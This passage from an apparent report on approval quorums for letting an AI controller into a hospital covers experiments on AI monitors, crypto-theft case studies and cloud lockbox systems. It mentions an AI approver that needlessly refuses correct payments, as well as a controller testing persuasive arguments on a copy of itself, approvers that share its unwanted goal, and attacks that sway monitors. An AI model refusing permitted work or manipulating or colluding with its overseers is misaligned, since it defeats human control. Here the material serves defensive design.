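Since the gate can't check the claim, the approvers have to check it against evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) compared ways of combining their verdicts. An AI agent proposed payments to suppliers, and twelve AI monitors each approved or refused every payment. Four small models, from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Google, each ran three monitors, one reading the invoice email, one the company's own record of the supplier, and one the supplier's web portal. Each source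 contained enough information to check the payment.

Zanolini fixed the main hypotheses and pass marks before collecting the data. Some test cases were frauds that an attacker wanted approved, and others were correct payments that an attacker wanted blocked. At most four of the twelve monitors approved the same fraud, because those that did had almost always read the same false source. Attacks on correct payments made up to ten monitors refuse, whichever source they had read.

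A plain vote handles this badly. It must require at least five approvals, because a single false source can produce four. But if ten monitors refuse a correct payment, only two approvals remain, so the payment fails. Zanolini's alternative approves a payment when the approving monitors have read at least two different sources between them. This rule accepts two approvals based on different sources and rejects four based on the same one.

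| Rule | Correct payments blocked |
| --- | --- |
| Approving monitors have read at least two sources | 0.9% |
| Best weighted vote | 7.4% |
| Best k-of-n vote | 33.2% |
| Majority of the twelve | 57.1% |

The source rule and the best weighted vote each let through about 0.1% of frauds. The blocking rates would be lower in ordinary use, because attackers targeted nearly all the correct payments in the test. The source rule's advantage over the best vote shrank from 6.5 percentage points to between 3.6 and 5.3 when the rules faced attacks aimed at a model they had not been tuned on. Three of the four results behind this range fell below the 5-point margin Zanolini had set in advance.

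Zanolini then tested four larger models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2, without fixing hypotheses beforehand. When Opus or Astra read each of the three sources, neither the source rule nor an ordinary 2-of-3 vote made any errors on the test cases. The two rules are the same when each source has one monitor. Requiring all three approvals blocked 31% of correct payments. DeepSeek was much easier to push into refusing, and the best rule for its three monitors still blocked 34.5% of correct payments.

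A hospital with three approvers can therefore keep its 2-of-3 rule and give each approver a separate source. Counting sources starts to matter when the hospital adds an approver who reads the same source as an existing one.

### The worst case and a repair

Zanolini also tested whether any rule could handle every attack in the experiment, and found that none could for the twelve AI monitors. One attack left only two monitors that reliably approved correct payments, and both had read the invoice. A false invoice could make the same two approve a fraud. A gate that receives only the list of approvers gets the same list in both cases, so any rule must either block the correct payment or allow the fraud. Under the terms set in advance, this counted as a negative result for the twelve monitors.

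Adding a fixed rule-checking program solved the problem for the attacks in the experiment. The program compares fields such as the account number and amount with the company's record of the supplier, so a false record can mislead it but arguments have no effect. Under the attack that had defeated the twelve monitors, the program still approved correct payments, so those payments had approvals from two sources. With all thirteen monitors, the source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, while the best vote blocked 5.8%. Zanolini had also planned this test in advance.

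If an attacker can falsify one record and also make every AI monitor refuse, payments need three such programs on three independent records, so that two can still approve. In general, tolerating b false records takes 2b + 1 programs. Zanolini concedes that with three programs this payment task wouldn't need AI monitors. AI monitors are useful for checks that require reading or judgement, such as whether an email describes a real emergency.

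### From payments to admitting a controller

Zanolini expects the results to apply to access grants if the approvers check each request against records that the requester doesn't control. The experiment did not test this, and the hospital's case is harder in several ways.

The sources in the payment task were designed to be independent, but in a ransomware attack, one intruder may have altered the network log, the monitoring dashboard and the pharmacy server. If the data from all three comes through the same compromised system, they count as one source. The pharmacist who goes downstairs to look at the server matters so much because the intruder can't edit what the pharmacist sees in the room, although the screen could still display something false.

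Checking a payment is also a factual check, because the account number either matches or it doesn't. Whether the pharmacy's files are encrypted is a factual question too, but whether the emergency justifies letting in a powerful AI is a judgement on which honest approvers can disagree. In the theory behind Zanolini's rule, coping with one faulty approver takes four approvers for a judgement and three for a factual check, which is the only kind the experiment covered.

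An AI approver could also be too cautious. Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the evidence showed apparent signs of tampering, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none. Requiring approvals from two out of three sources works if only one source looks suspicious. During a ransomware attack, all three might, so an approver like Opus could refuse help when the hospital needs it most. The hospital should test its AI approvers on records from real attacks before relying on them.

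The experiment also assumed that the person asking for the payment was honest, but the hospital worries mainly about forged or manipulated requests. A capable controller could also argue far better than the attackers in the experiment. Zanolini found no way to persuade Opus to approve a fraud, but the search cost only about $76.

### Mixing people, AI agents and fixed programs

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how much a fixed program adds to an AI judge. Yang gave 1,119 proposed actions by AI agents to four AI judges and a program with 174 text-matching rules. The correct response was to block 560 of them. The table compares a pair of Claude models with one Claude model plus the program.

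| Pair | Each misses alone | Both would miss if errors were independent | Both missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| One AI judge and the program | 10.5% and 13.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The last column is the rate at which bad actions get through under a 2-of-2 rule. The program had a higher error rate on its own than the AI judge but was a much better second approver. Across all the pairs, counting a referral to a person as a miss, two AI judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent judges, while an AI judge and the program were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Pairs of AI judges from different companies did no better than pairs from the same company, at least where Yang had reliable records of which model had answered.

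Fixed programs work poorly on cases their designers did not anticipate. On a set of unfamiliar actions, mostly involving cloud systems, Yang's program missed 53% of the bad ones. Adding rules for cloud systems cut the program's overall misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that had got past any group of three AI judges. Yang did not test attackers who adapted to the rules, and anyone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

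These experiments don't measure how often people and AI agents make the same mistakes, and Kohli leaves open whether panels of both would be more independent. That probably depends on whether the people read anything besides the AI agents' summaries.

For the pharmacy, a mixed panel of five could look like this:

| Approver | What it checks | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed program | Whether a set of test files on the pharmacy server still opens | Misses anything its authors didn't foresee |
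| Two AI agents from different companies | The network log and the backup system's records | Likely to make the same mistakes |
| Pharmacist | The server itself, in person | May be asleep or off site |
| Medical director | Whether the wards can manage until morning | Relies on what ward staff report |

The hospital could require three approvals and count the two AI agents as one approver. Every grant would then need at least one person, because the program and the AI agents could supply only two approvals between them. But nobody could admit the controller if both people were unreachable. If each is unreachable on 20% of nights, independently of the other, that happens on 4% of nights.

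Counting the AI approval only if both agents agree would be safer. At the error rates of Yang's two Claude models, both would sign a bad request 5.2% of the time, but at least one would sign it 15.8% of the time. If either agent refused, the program and both people would all have to approve.

The gate can apply this rule only if it can identify the approvers. A threshold signature hides their identities, so a mixed panel works better with separate signatures. The program should also run its own test instead of reading the traffic agent's report, because a false report could otherwise produce two approvals. Zanolini recommends giving AI monitors structured data without the requesting agent's free text. In the hospital, the AI approvers would see the logs and the fields of the grant but not the controller's argument for getting access.

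### Approvers that share a model with the controller

The controller's key never counts towards the threshold. But a local agent that runs on the same model as the controller can use its own key to cast the vote the controller would have cast.

Suppose the controller misreads a noisy log and wrongly concludes that the pharmacy needs it. An independent approver that misses 10% of bad requests would stop nine out of ten such mistakes. A copy of the controller reading the same log would probably make the same mistake and stop very few. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for the cases in between. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, the chance that both miss the same fault rises linearly with the correlation between their errors, from 1% at a correlation of 0 to 6.4% at 0.6 and 10% at 1.

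In their model, an AI auditor may share a model family and version, alignment data, tools, safety filters or a host computer with the system it audits. Each shared element adds another way for both to miss the same fault.

If the controller and the approver run on the same model, a controller that wants access could test arguments on a copy of itself and send the approver whichever works best. If training has given the model an unwanted goal, the approver may share it and need no persuading. Zanolini also cites a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. None of the experiments described here had an AI approver judge a request from a copy of itself, so the size of the risk is unknown. Kohli found only a small difference between same-developer and mixed pairs, but this offers little reassurance because each same-developer pair consisted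 of two different models.

Using another company's model is a sensible minimum. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that reviewers from a different model family found faults in 3 of 19 software fixes that models from a single family had approved. Researchers in AI control, who study how to oversee models that may be working against their users, often choose a monitor too weak to scheme. For the hospital, that would mean an older or smaller model, which is less likely to share the controller's abilities and aims. But attacks on Zanolini's small models often made them refuse correct payments, so the hospital would also have to test a weak approver for needless refusals.

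The hospital can write this into the gate's policy. Each grant already names the controller's model version, so the gate can ignore approvals from any agent on its list that runs the same model or a closely related one. The hospital needs to check the list after every update, because a vendor could move the traffic agent onto the controller's model without the hospital noticing.

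## Deployed quorums that approved the wrong thing

The largest public record of attacks on quorums comes from companies that hold cryptocurrency. They guard large sums with multisignatures and split keys, thieves attack them constantly, and anyone can inspect the payments afterwards on a public blockchain. Like the hospital, these companies had requests, approvers and a gate that acts on valid signatures, and the signatures were valid in each of the five thefts below.

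| Case | Rule in force | What failed | Amount taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bybit, February 2025 | At least three signatures | The approvers' view of the request | About $1.46 billion |
| Drift, April 2026 | 2-of-5 | The timing of the grant | $285 million |
| Liquid, September 2026 | 11-of-15 | The automatic checks | $319 million, 85% of it soon returned |
| Binance, October 2026 | Split key, threshold not stated | The request channel | About $6.3 billion, of which $2.85 billion was later frozen or intercepted |
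| THORChain, May 2026 | Threshold ECDSA signature | The cryptography | About $10.7 million |

### Bybit: three approvers and one false screen

The exchange Bybit kept much of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a Safe account that needed at least three signatures. Thieves robbed the account without stealing any of the signers' keys. A developer at Safe, a separate company, downloaded a malicious software project on 4 February 2025. The thieves used the developer's laptop to get into Safe's cloud account and altered Safe's website between 19 and 21 February, according to The Hacker News' *Safe{Wallet} Confirms North Korean TraderTraitor Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025).

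Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out what the altered page did when a Bybit signer approved a request:

1. It saved a copy of the real request, which was a routine transfer.
2. It swapped in a request to replace the program that controlled the account.
3. It sent the swapped request to the approver's signing device.
4. Once the approver had signed, it put the real request back, apparently so that the next approver would also see a routine transfer.

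The thieves who robbed Bybit collected three valid signatures on the same hidden transaction and submitted them. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* puts the loss at about $1.46 billion. It cites Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who said the page showed one transaction while the signing device received another.

The approvers could have noticed the swap on their signing devices, but only with difficulty. Rivas and colleagues show that such devices display long strings of code at best, and that the most important change was in a single field, from 0 to 1. Bybit had also approved a legitimate request with that field set to 1 on 14 January, so even a careful approver might have accepted the change.

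Rivas and colleagues suggest readable signing devices, an account that can only make transfers, and an internal service that compares each request with a written policy. The service looks the most reliable because it doesn't depend on three people reading code. Bybit's account usually sent ether to another Bybit wallet, so a rule limiting it to approved transfers would have stopped the theft. The service would need to read the text that the device was about to sign, since Safe's page showed a harmless transfer. The account would also have to require the service's approval, because anyone holding three signatures could otherwise submit them without it.

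The hospital would have the same weakness if all its approvers used one vendor's app. At least one of them should read the grant on a device that gets its software from a different source. The mismatch at Bybit between what people saw and what they signed also occurred in the 2024 thefts from WazirX ($230 million) and Radiant Capital ($50 million), according to Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025).

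### Drift: approvals saved for later

At Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, any two of five council members could change how the system worked, with immediate effect. Of the five cases, this one most closely resembles wrongly admitting a controller, because the two members who signed handed over administrative control rather than approving a payment. The thieves then took a series of steps that no council member had approved.

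Solana transactions normally expire soon after signing. The thieves used an option called a durable nonce, a stored number that keeps a signed transaction valid until somebody changes the number. It is unrelated to the secret nonces that approvers use to compute signatures. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) gives this timeline:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 23 March 2026 | At least two council members have signed transactions that will not expire |
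| 27 March | Drift changes a council member, which voids those signatures |
| By 30 March | The thieves have two valid signatures again |
| 1 April | About a minute after Drift makes a test withdrawal, the thieves submit the signed transactions and take control |

The thieves then used their new powers to list a worthless token of their own as collateral, inflate its price and relax withdrawal limits. They borrowed real assets against the token and took out $285.3 million in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

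BlockSec published this analysis two days after the theft, before Drift had released a full report. The claim that phishing or misleading requests led the members to sign is therefore an inference, though BlockSec found no sign that anyone had stolen their keys.

The change of council member cancelled every approval collected under the old rules, as the policy version does in the hospital's grant. This gave Drift only a few more days, and BlockSec suspects that it also helped the thieves, because members expect unusual administrative requests during such a change. When a hospital replaces an approver, it should tell the others in advance exactly what they will have to sign.

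An expiry time would have made the thieves collect both signatures shortly before using them. BlockSec also recommends a timelock, a compulsory wait between approval and effect. With a 24-hour timelock, the transfer of control would have been visible on the blockchain before it took effect, but this would have helped only if somebody was watching and had the power to cancel the transfer.

A pharmacy under attack can't wait 24 hours, but the hospital can let a narrow two-hour grant take effect immediately while making any change to the gate or the list of approvers wait a day. Drift's withdrawal limits might have contained the theft, but whoever had administrative control could relax them, which is why the gate should stay outside the scope of every grant.

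### Liquid: eleven signers and one faulty check

Liquid is a payment network that runs alongside Bitcoin. Users lock bitcoin in a shared reserve, receive the same number of Liquid coins, and give those coins up to get their bitcoin back. A federation of companies runs the network, and 11 of its 15 signers must sign before any bitcoin leaves the reserve (Narula, 2026, *liquid hack*). On 6 September 2026, the signers released about 4,000 bitcoin in return for coins that attackers had created from nothing.

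Liquid hides the amounts in its transactions. Its software checks that the hidden inputs and outputs balance, and checks a proof that no output is negative. Without the second check, someone with one coin could create outputs of 4,001 and −4,000 coins, which balance, and then spend the 4,001.

Checking the proofs takes a lot of computing, so the software stored earlier results and reused them. CertiK's *Liquid Network Incident Analysis* traces the fault to the labels on these stored results, which could be the same for two different proofs. The attackers first got a result stored under the label that their later proof would have. When they then submitted the transaction that created the false coins, the software reused the stored result instead of checking the new proof.

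The Liquid federation's signers approved a withdrawal because their software treated false coins as real. TRM Labs' *2026’s Biggest Hack To Date* (2026) reports that the attackers created the coins at 13:53 UTC and requested the withdrawal by 14:06, and that the federation paid out at 14:28. Each of the payment's 83 inputs had exactly 11 valid signatures, according to Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream’s Liquid Network*. Liquid said that nobody had compromised any keys.

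Gizmodo (2026) reports that nodes running other official versions of the software apparently rejected the false transaction and stopped at the previous block. The payout came more than half an hour later, so a rule that suspended withdrawals whenever nodes disagreed could have prevented the theft. Five signers running unaffected software could also have blocked it, since the other ten could not have supplied the eleven signatures needed. A cap on withdrawals would have worked too, because this one request took about 95% of the reserve.

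The fixed program on the hospital's mixed panel tests whether files on the pharmacy server still open. If the program stores test results and mixes up two servers, it will keep approving requests based on evidence from the wrong machine. If the panel ran three copies of the program, all three would approve because of the same mistake.

The attackers returned about 3,400 bitcoin the next day and kept about 600. The Block's *Liquid Network restores full bitcoin backing following $320 million exploit* (2026) reports that Blockstream, the company behind Liquid's technology, had made up the shortfall by 3 November. A hospital can't undo a leak of patient records in this way.

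### Binance: valid signatures on requests nobody authorised

The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026 is the largest on record. Binance splits control of its wallet keys among several parties, but the thieves got valid signatures by reaching the system that requests them.

Binance's first statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*, reported "no evidence of any wallet private key leak". It said that an attacker might have used an engineer's laptop to submit unauthorised withdrawals. The fuller account on 3 November described a campaign of several months. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) sets out the steps:

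- In June, an engineer who was trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded tampered software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the affected credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues.
- In September, the attackers interviewed another employee for a fake job and had the employee download a coding assignment containing malware.
- On 20 October, they used that employee's computer and an internal AI tool to take over two more engineers' devices. On one they found a permission to deploy software.
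- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to deploy a program that started the theft.

TRM Labs reached a similar conclusion from the payments, as Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) explains. On Ethereum, a Binance wallet had signed a delegation that let the attackers' program move its funds. That delegation alone could have resulted from phishing, but wallets on nine other blockchains had also sent money through ordinary signed transfers. Live Trading News' *Binance* (2026), an article that promotes a signing product, quotes TRM's finding that the wallets "produced valid signatures for the attacker". The most likely explanation, according to TRM, was that the attackers could make the signing system sign whatever they chose.

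These findings are not equally firm:

| Finding | Basis | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wallets on ten blockchains sent funds with valid signatures | Public transaction records | Anyone can check, though analysts' totals range from $6.36 billion to $6.43 billion |
| No private key leaked | Binance's first search for evidence | Preliminary |
| The signing system signed for the attackers | TRM's reading of the payments and Binance's initial report | Well supported, but an outside review is still to come |
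| The attackers used an internal AI tool | Binance's initial report | Preliminary; Binance had not explained how the tool was misused |
| North Korean hackers were responsible | The FBI and TRM, which has high confidence | North Korea rejects the claim |

The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that Binance plans reviews by independent experts. Until those appear, the best available account is that the request channel failed, though the details could change.

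A split key gives little protection if every holder's computer automatically signs what one internal service sends it. Each holder would need to compare the request with a separate record, such as the customer's original withdrawal order. These transactions had bypassed the normal withdrawal process, so there should have been no matching orders. The hospital faces a similar danger if an AI tool manages the approvers' phones and can approve requests in the approval app, because an attacker who controls the tool can then approve a grant whatever the threshold.

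The split key also made the theft harder to stop. According to Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026), Binance halted withdrawals, but that didn't cancel the delegation on Ethereum, and no single key could revoke it. Binance had to run a special procedure, which it finished at 00:10 UTC, more than three and a half hours after the attackers had emptied the main Ethereum wallet. A hospital could have its approvers sign a revocation whenever they sign a grant and store it at the gate. Revoking access too early could interrupt a repair, so the gate should have its own rule for when to use the revocation.

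### THORChain: one participant and 864 failures

THORChain is a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies. Its funds sit in vaults, each controlled by a group of computers that hold shares of one key. New operators can join by putting up a deposit. According to THORChain (2026), one operator joined on 13 May 2026 and had the whole key to one of the five vaults by 15 May.

The network used a threshold version of ECDSA, in which participants multiply their secret numbers using encryption that allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Each participant supplies an encryption key built around a large number that should be the product of exactly two large primes. The newcomer supplied a key whose number was the product of many small primes. The software checked only the number's size and whether it had a few very small factors, so the bad key passed.

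The newcomer then deliberately made signing attempts fail. Because of the faulty key and two weaknesses in the signing software's checks, each failure revealed a little about another participant's share. THORChain counted 864 failures in two and a half days. Failed signings are common on the network and carry small penalties, which the newcomer paid. Once it had learned enough, it rebuilt the full key and signed payments alone.

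THORChain had copied its signing software from Binance's public library. Binance had fixed two of the three flaws in August 2023 and the third in 2024, but THORChain was still using an older version. Rekt's *THORChain* quotes a researcher's estimate that the copy was about three years and at least two major security releases behind.

THORChain's developers had judged each of the three flaws minor. Researchers had publicly described only one of them, which gave an attacker roughly a 1 in 131,000 chance of learning something useful in each signing session. Nobody had shown that the other two could turn that small chance into a reliable attack. The developers' mistake was judging security fixes one at a time, and it would most benefit an attacker able to search for combinations of flaws, as a capable AI could.

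Installing the fixes would have prevented the attack. Monitoring could also have stopped it partway through, because one participant caused far more failures than the rest. THORChain now plans to track failures by participant and is considering making newcomers start with smaller vaults.

Before signing a payment, each computer checked whether the vault would still have enough money, but the attacker could sign without using any of them. Another check detected the missing funds within minutes and began to halt activity automatically, but this was too late to prevent the loss. The other four vaults lost nothing because each had its own key. A hospital group with twenty sites could likewise limit its losses by giving each site a separate key.

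### Where a higher threshold would have helped

The Drift theft is the only case here that a higher threshold would clearly have made harder. The thieves needed two of five members to sign a misleading request, and a 3-of-5 rule would have required them to fool a third member.

Expiry might have mattered more. To compare the two defences using invented figures, suppose each member has a 5% chance each week of signing a misleading request, independently of the others, and the thieves keep trying for ten weeks.

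| Rule | Chance of success if signatures never expire | Chance if they expire at the end of each week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-of-5 | 67% | 20% |
| 3-of-5 | 32% | 1.2% |

If signatures never expire, each member has a 40% chance of signing within the ten weeks, and the thieves can combine signatures from different weeks. Adding a weekly expiry to the 2-of-5 rule therefore helps more than adding a third signature, and doing both helps far more than either alone. The 15-minute limit in the hospital's policy would give the thieves even less time to collect signatures.

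At Bybit, a fourth or fifth approver who used the same website would have received the same false request. More approvals would have helped only if an added approver had used other software or understood the code on the signing device. At Liquid, raising the threshold from 11 to 13 would have cut the refusals needed to block the payment from five to three. This would have stopped the theft if at least three signers had run unaffected software, but would have made no difference if none had.

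More key shares would probably not have helped Binance if the computers holding them signed automatically. THORChain's attacker would have had to collect fragments of more shares, which would have taken longer but wouldn't have required persuading anyone else. The attack took only two and a half days, so a modest increase in the number of shares would have delayed it very little.

In April 2026, thieves stole $292 million from KelpDAO, whose system for moving assets between blockchains relied on one verifier. That verifier received a false report from compromised computers and approved the transfer. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) calls this single-verifier setup the defining weakness. A second verifier could have refused the transfer if it had used a different data source.

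### Refused requests rarely make the news

We can't calculate a failure rate from the published cases. Suppose five quorums approved a forged request in the past two years. The published record of thefts would be the same whether thieves had tried ten quorums and half had failed, or had tried 5,000 and one in a thousand had failed.

Companies have little reason to announce that an approver rejected a strange request, and may not notice that it was an attack. In a rare count of failed attacks, Binance said it had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. That count includes fake interviews and malicious software that may have been stopped long before anyone asked for a signature, so it doesn't show how many forged requests approvers refused.

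Even an attack that defenders stop can help a later one. Binance's security team caught the June intrusion and replaced the computer, but what the attackers had learned helped them choose their next targets. Someone counting incidents could record June as either a successful defense or the first step in the largest theft on record.

A few huge thefts also dominate the totals. The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026) reports that the Drift and KelpDAO thefts made up 3% of incidents in the first four months of the year but 76% of the losses. By early September, TRM Labs had counted 333 thefts worth about $1.73 billion. Binance then lost more than three times that amount in one evening. Many of those 333 thefts had nothing to do with quorums, and nobody has published how many quorum-protected accounts thieves attacked without success.

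This selection of cases can make quorums look worse than they are. In four of the five, there is no public evidence that thieves stole the approvers' keys. In the fifth, THORChain, the attacker recovered other participants' key shares through flaws in the signing software. Stealing keys from one approver after another may be hard enough that thieves look for another method. It does happen, though, and TRM Labs mentions stolen validator keys as a cause of earlier large thefts from similar systems. The five cases are therefore better evidence of what attackers target when keys are well protected than of whether splitting keys is worthwhile.

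Early reports can also misclassify a case. On the day of the Bybit theft, Trail of Bits wrote that attackers appeared to have compromised several signers' devices. Safe's investigation later traced the false screens to a Safe developer's laptop. Based on the first explanation, Bybit would have bought its signers better-protected computers, which would not have fixed the altered website.

A wrongly admitted controller could be much harder to notice than a theft. A transfer of stolen bitcoin appears on a public ledger within minutes, but a controller that enters the hospital on a false alarm, fixes a small fault and leaves may look like a success, even if it copied patient records. To learn how often its approvers make mistakes, the hospital would have to keep every request, including the refused ones, and have somebody check later whether the emergency was real. If several hospitals pooled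 those records, they could estimate a failure rate, which nobody can do from the cryptocurrency thefts.

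## Deployed systems when approvers are slow, absent or locked out

A quorum can fail because attackers get signatures too easily, as in the cryptocurrency thefts, or because the signatures never arrive. The hospital might discover the second problem only on the night it needs the controller. Microsoft and Amazon have planned for missing signatures in their cloud services, and an association of cryptographers ran into the problem during its own election.

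### Microsoft asks the customer

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox is probably the closest widely used system to the hospital's gate. Microsoft engineers know how to repair a customer's email system but have no standing access to the messages in it. If an engineer needs to open them, the customer normally has to agree first.

Microsoft describes how its engineers get access to customers' systems in Microsoft 365, its package of email, file storage and office software. The process usually starts when a customer reports a fault. An engineer who can't fix it without access files a request stating the service, start time and expected duration. Once a Microsoft manager approves the request, the customer's designated approvers get an email. If none of them approves within 12 hours, the request lapses. If one does, the engineer gets access for at most four hours, after which it ends automatically. Only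 the customer can choose its approvers.

One approver at the customer is enough. An outsider who tricked that approver would still need an engineer and a manager at Microsoft to use the approval. But a customer worried about Microsoft itself can rely only on that one person's judgment. The hospital would be in the same position if it required two approvals and let the controller's operator supply one of them.

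The outsider also makes the request to enter. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, an engineer may request access because Microsoft has noticed a problem the customer never reported. Microsoft lets the approver open the support ticket behind a request and see its history. The hospital's approval screen should also show who first asked for help, because a request that began with the controller deserves more suspicion than one that began with the night technician.

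Requests in Azure and in Power Platform, Microsoft's tools for building business software, stay open for four days instead of 12 hours. In Power Platform, an approved engineer gets eight hours of access, which the customer can't shorten or revoke. Microsoft's *Securely access customer data by using Customer Lockbox in Power Platform* warns that waiting for approval could prolong outages. Four days gives an approver time to return from a long weekend, but the fault may have changed by then, and a four-day-old description of the problem would be nearly useless to a pharmacy under attack.

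### Entry without the customer's approval

Microsoft can also gain access without sending the customer a Customer Lockbox request in what it calls "break glass" events, such as a major outage or security incident that requires urgent action. Microsoft describes these events as rare and says that most don't require access to customer data. Customer Lockbox also sends no request when an engineer sees data by accident, for example while recording network traffic to trace a fault, or when a government makes a legal demand for the data.

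Microsoft's emergency exception is easy to defend, since few customers would want the company to wait 12 hours for permission to end a worldwide outage. But Microsoft decides when an emergency has begun, and a ransomware attack on a hospital could easily qualify. If one company sold the hospital its gate, ran the controller and kept a similar exception, it could act without the quorum's approval in the cases that matter most.

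A customer can make such an entry less useful. Miller (2026) recommends in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft* that customers first take proper control of their encryption keys, so that their data stays secure even if Microsoft gets into the systems that store it. Encryption doesn't stop anyone from deleting data or switching off a server, though, and a controller restoring patient records would need the keys anyway. The hospital should also get a written list of every way the supplier can open the gate without a quorum. The gate should report each use to all the approvers through a channel the supplier doesn't control.

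### Keeping the approvers out of the failed system

In June 2025, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, introduced Multi-party approval, a service that lets customers regain access to their own backups when a quorum of approvers agrees (AWS, 2025). Suppose attackers take over a hospital's main AWS account. The backups are intact in a locked vault, but the hospital can't log in to reach them. Previously, it would have had to go through AWS's support staff. Now it can use an account the attackers have never touched to request access, and a team of approvers it named in advance votes on the request. According to AWS, even an attacker with full control of the original account can't prevent the hospital from recovering its backups this way.

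AWS's setup instructions require a team of three to 20 approvers, at least two of whom must approve a request. Under AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, requests expire after 24 hours and a missing vote counts as a rejection. If the vote succeeds, the clean account can copy and restore the vault's data but can't change or delete the originals.

AWS advises customers to keep the approval team in a second organisation with its own accounts and login system. It explains that if backups and everyday systems share logins, one stolen credential can let an attacker encrypt the data and block its recovery. An approval team that shares those logins has the same weakness. If the medical director signs in to the approval app with a hospital account, whoever controls the hospital's accounts can disable that login, or perhaps reset the password and vote as the director. AWS recommends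 a different vendor's login service for the approvers, which needs to hold only their accounts.

For the hospital, this means the approvers should be its own people but have phones, logins and contact details that still work when its network fails. The gate and its list of approvers must survive the failure too. The hospital also has to finish the setup before an attack. AWS warns customers to connect the approval team to the recovery account in advance, because they can't do it during an incident if they have lost the account that owns the team.

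The login administrator of a second organisation could reset an approver's credentials and vote in that person's name. To prevent this, AWS (2026) began in February to require a six-digit code with every vote, sent to the approver's registered email address. In May, AWS (2026) extended the rule to votes on backup vaults. But nobody can vote if the codes go to hospital email addresses and the ransomware has taken down the email system. According to AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults*, AWS stores approval teams only in its Northern Virginia region, so teams everywhere depend on the data centres there.

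Approval teams can also become unresponsive without anyone noticing, as members change jobs or ignore their email. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test requests that show which approvers respond, and recommended running a test every 90 days.

Replacing missing members can be difficult because any change to a team needs the team's own approval. This stops an administrator from adding accomplices, but a team with too few active members can't vote in replacements. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting*, the customer then has to send AWS Support a new list of approvers and a statement of the business impact, and AWS decides whether to help restore the team. So AWS has a way around the quorum as well. Someone who kept the real approvers from answering and then posed as the customer might get to choose the new team, unless AWS checked carefully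 who was asking.

### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) voided an election in 2025 because one trustee lost a key that could not be replaced. Its members had voted for three directors and four officers from 17 October to 16 November using Helios, an online system that keeps ballots encrypted. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and the count needed all three parts. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that two trustees uploaded their contributions but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his key. The association reran the election from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and voter list.

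The association had chosen 3-of-3 so that no two trustees could determine the outcome or read individual votes without the third. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. For the rerun, the association moved to 2-of-3 and promised trustees clearer written procedures. Yung resigned, and Michel Abdalla took over as trustee. The written procedures may help as much as the new threshold, since Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) had already observed that election trustees rarely understand their responsibilities clearly.

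Under the new rule, two trustees could now collude, as one commenter on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out, and the old rule was meant to prevent that. Another commenter proposed 3-of-5. The comparison of the rules below assumes that each trustee independently has a 2% chance of losing a key during the election, which is an invented figure.

| Rule | Trustees who must collude | Lost keys the rule can bear | Chance that lost keys void the election |
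| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 0 | 5.9% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 1 | 0.12% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 2 | 0.008% |

A 3-of-5 rule still requires three people to collude and can tolerate two lost keys. The association would have had to find two more dependable trustees, and anyone trying to corrupt three could have chosen among ten possible groups instead of one. Even with those drawbacks, 3-of-5 still looks better than 2-of-3.

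The same accident would probably do less harm at the hospital. The association needed the lost key to read votes that members had already cast, so a new key could not replace it. A hospital that loses too many signing shares can create a new key and set its gate to accept that one, but nobody can admit the controller until then. A pharmacy can't wait another month, though, as the association could while its members voted again.

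A rehearsal can catch a lost key early if approvers use their keys in it, whereas an approver can answer a test email without realising that their key is gone. Without such checks, a 2-of-3 group could lose one key unnoticed, and losing a second would then lock it out, just as losing one key locks out a 3-of-3 group.

### Five fallbacks for the hospital

Suppose the hospital uses a 3-of-5 rule and the technician requests the controller at 02:12. Under the earlier waiting-time model, three approvals take 47 minutes on average. By 03:00, only two approvers have signed. The hospital could have planned for this in several ways.

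| Fallback | What happens | How an attacker could exploit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal by default | The gate stays shut until a third approver signs | Silence three approvers to keep help out |
| Alternates | The gate also accepts approvals from two substitutes | Trick or bribe a substitute |
| Advance consent | A grant that the approvers signed earlier takes effect in a named emergency | Cause or fake that emergency |
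| Lower threshold after a delay | Two approvals are enough after 72 hours | Silence the other approvers and wait |
| Read-only entry | Two approvers let the controller look but not change anything | Use what the controller can see to steal data or win over approvers |

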